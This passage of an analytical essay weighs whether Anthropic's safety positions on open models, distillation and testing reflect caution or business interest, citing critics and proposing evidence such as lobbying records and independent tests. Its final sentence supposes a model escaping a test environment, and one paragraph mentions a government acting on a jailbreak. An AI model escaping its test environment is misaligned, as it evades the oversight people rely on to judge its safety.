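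His objection to the distillation crackdown is strong if the danger is a criminal using a published model. It does not address Amodei's greater fear, because China's government would not submit a secret military model for an American test. Making distillation harder might delay that model. But it would also protect Anthropic's revenue, so the proposal is weak evidence of which reason matters more to the company.

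Whether Masnick's worry about testing is justified depends partly on how a government writes the rules. Amodei supported exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academia, which would spare most small developers. But an exemption would not help a small company that built a very capable model, the kind of competitor the leading labs have most reason to fear.

Masnick also argued that flaws in open software have historically been fixed faster, and that Amodei offered little evidence that AI was different. Amodei's example, though, was a virus, not a software flaw. Masnick found it convenient that a company known for describing its own tools as dangerous also wanted limits on cheaper ones. That is a good reason to check Anthropic's evidence, but it does not show that the evidence is wrong.

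According to Kahn, Amodei went further in August and wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks replied that Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

### Evidence that would separate caution from self-interest

Most of what a closed AI company does in the name of safety also helps its business, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where safety and business interests conflict. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is one such case, because it probably cost the company billions of dollars. Its 2026 limit on help with AI research was less reassuring, because it hampered possible competitors and was hidden from users.

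Lobbying records would test the most serious accusation. If government papers showed that Anthropic had proposed a ban on open models, Amodei's denial would be false. If they showed that other companies had proposed it, or that nobody had, Sacks would have much less support for singling out Anthropic. Drafts of bills would also show whether companies privately removed duties they supported in public.

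A company's reaction to rules that bind it is also informative. Constantin points out that when Washington restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic argued against it. The objection does not prove hypocrisy, because Anthropic had asked for agreed tests and the government had acted on one narrow jailbreak. A better test would be whether Anthropic accepted a delay after an independent body found one of its models unsafe under published rules.

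Independent tests could expose self-interest on both sides. Amodei says testing should decide whether open models are too risky. If a strong open model passed and Anthropic still wanted to restrict it, safety would be a poor explanation for the company's position. Nvidia's or Meta's argument that openness improves safety would look equally self-serving if they still wanted a model's weights published after it had clearly failed.

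What a company discloses is also evidence of its motives. A company that cared mainly about safety would report a model's escape from a test environment even if the news helped its competitors.
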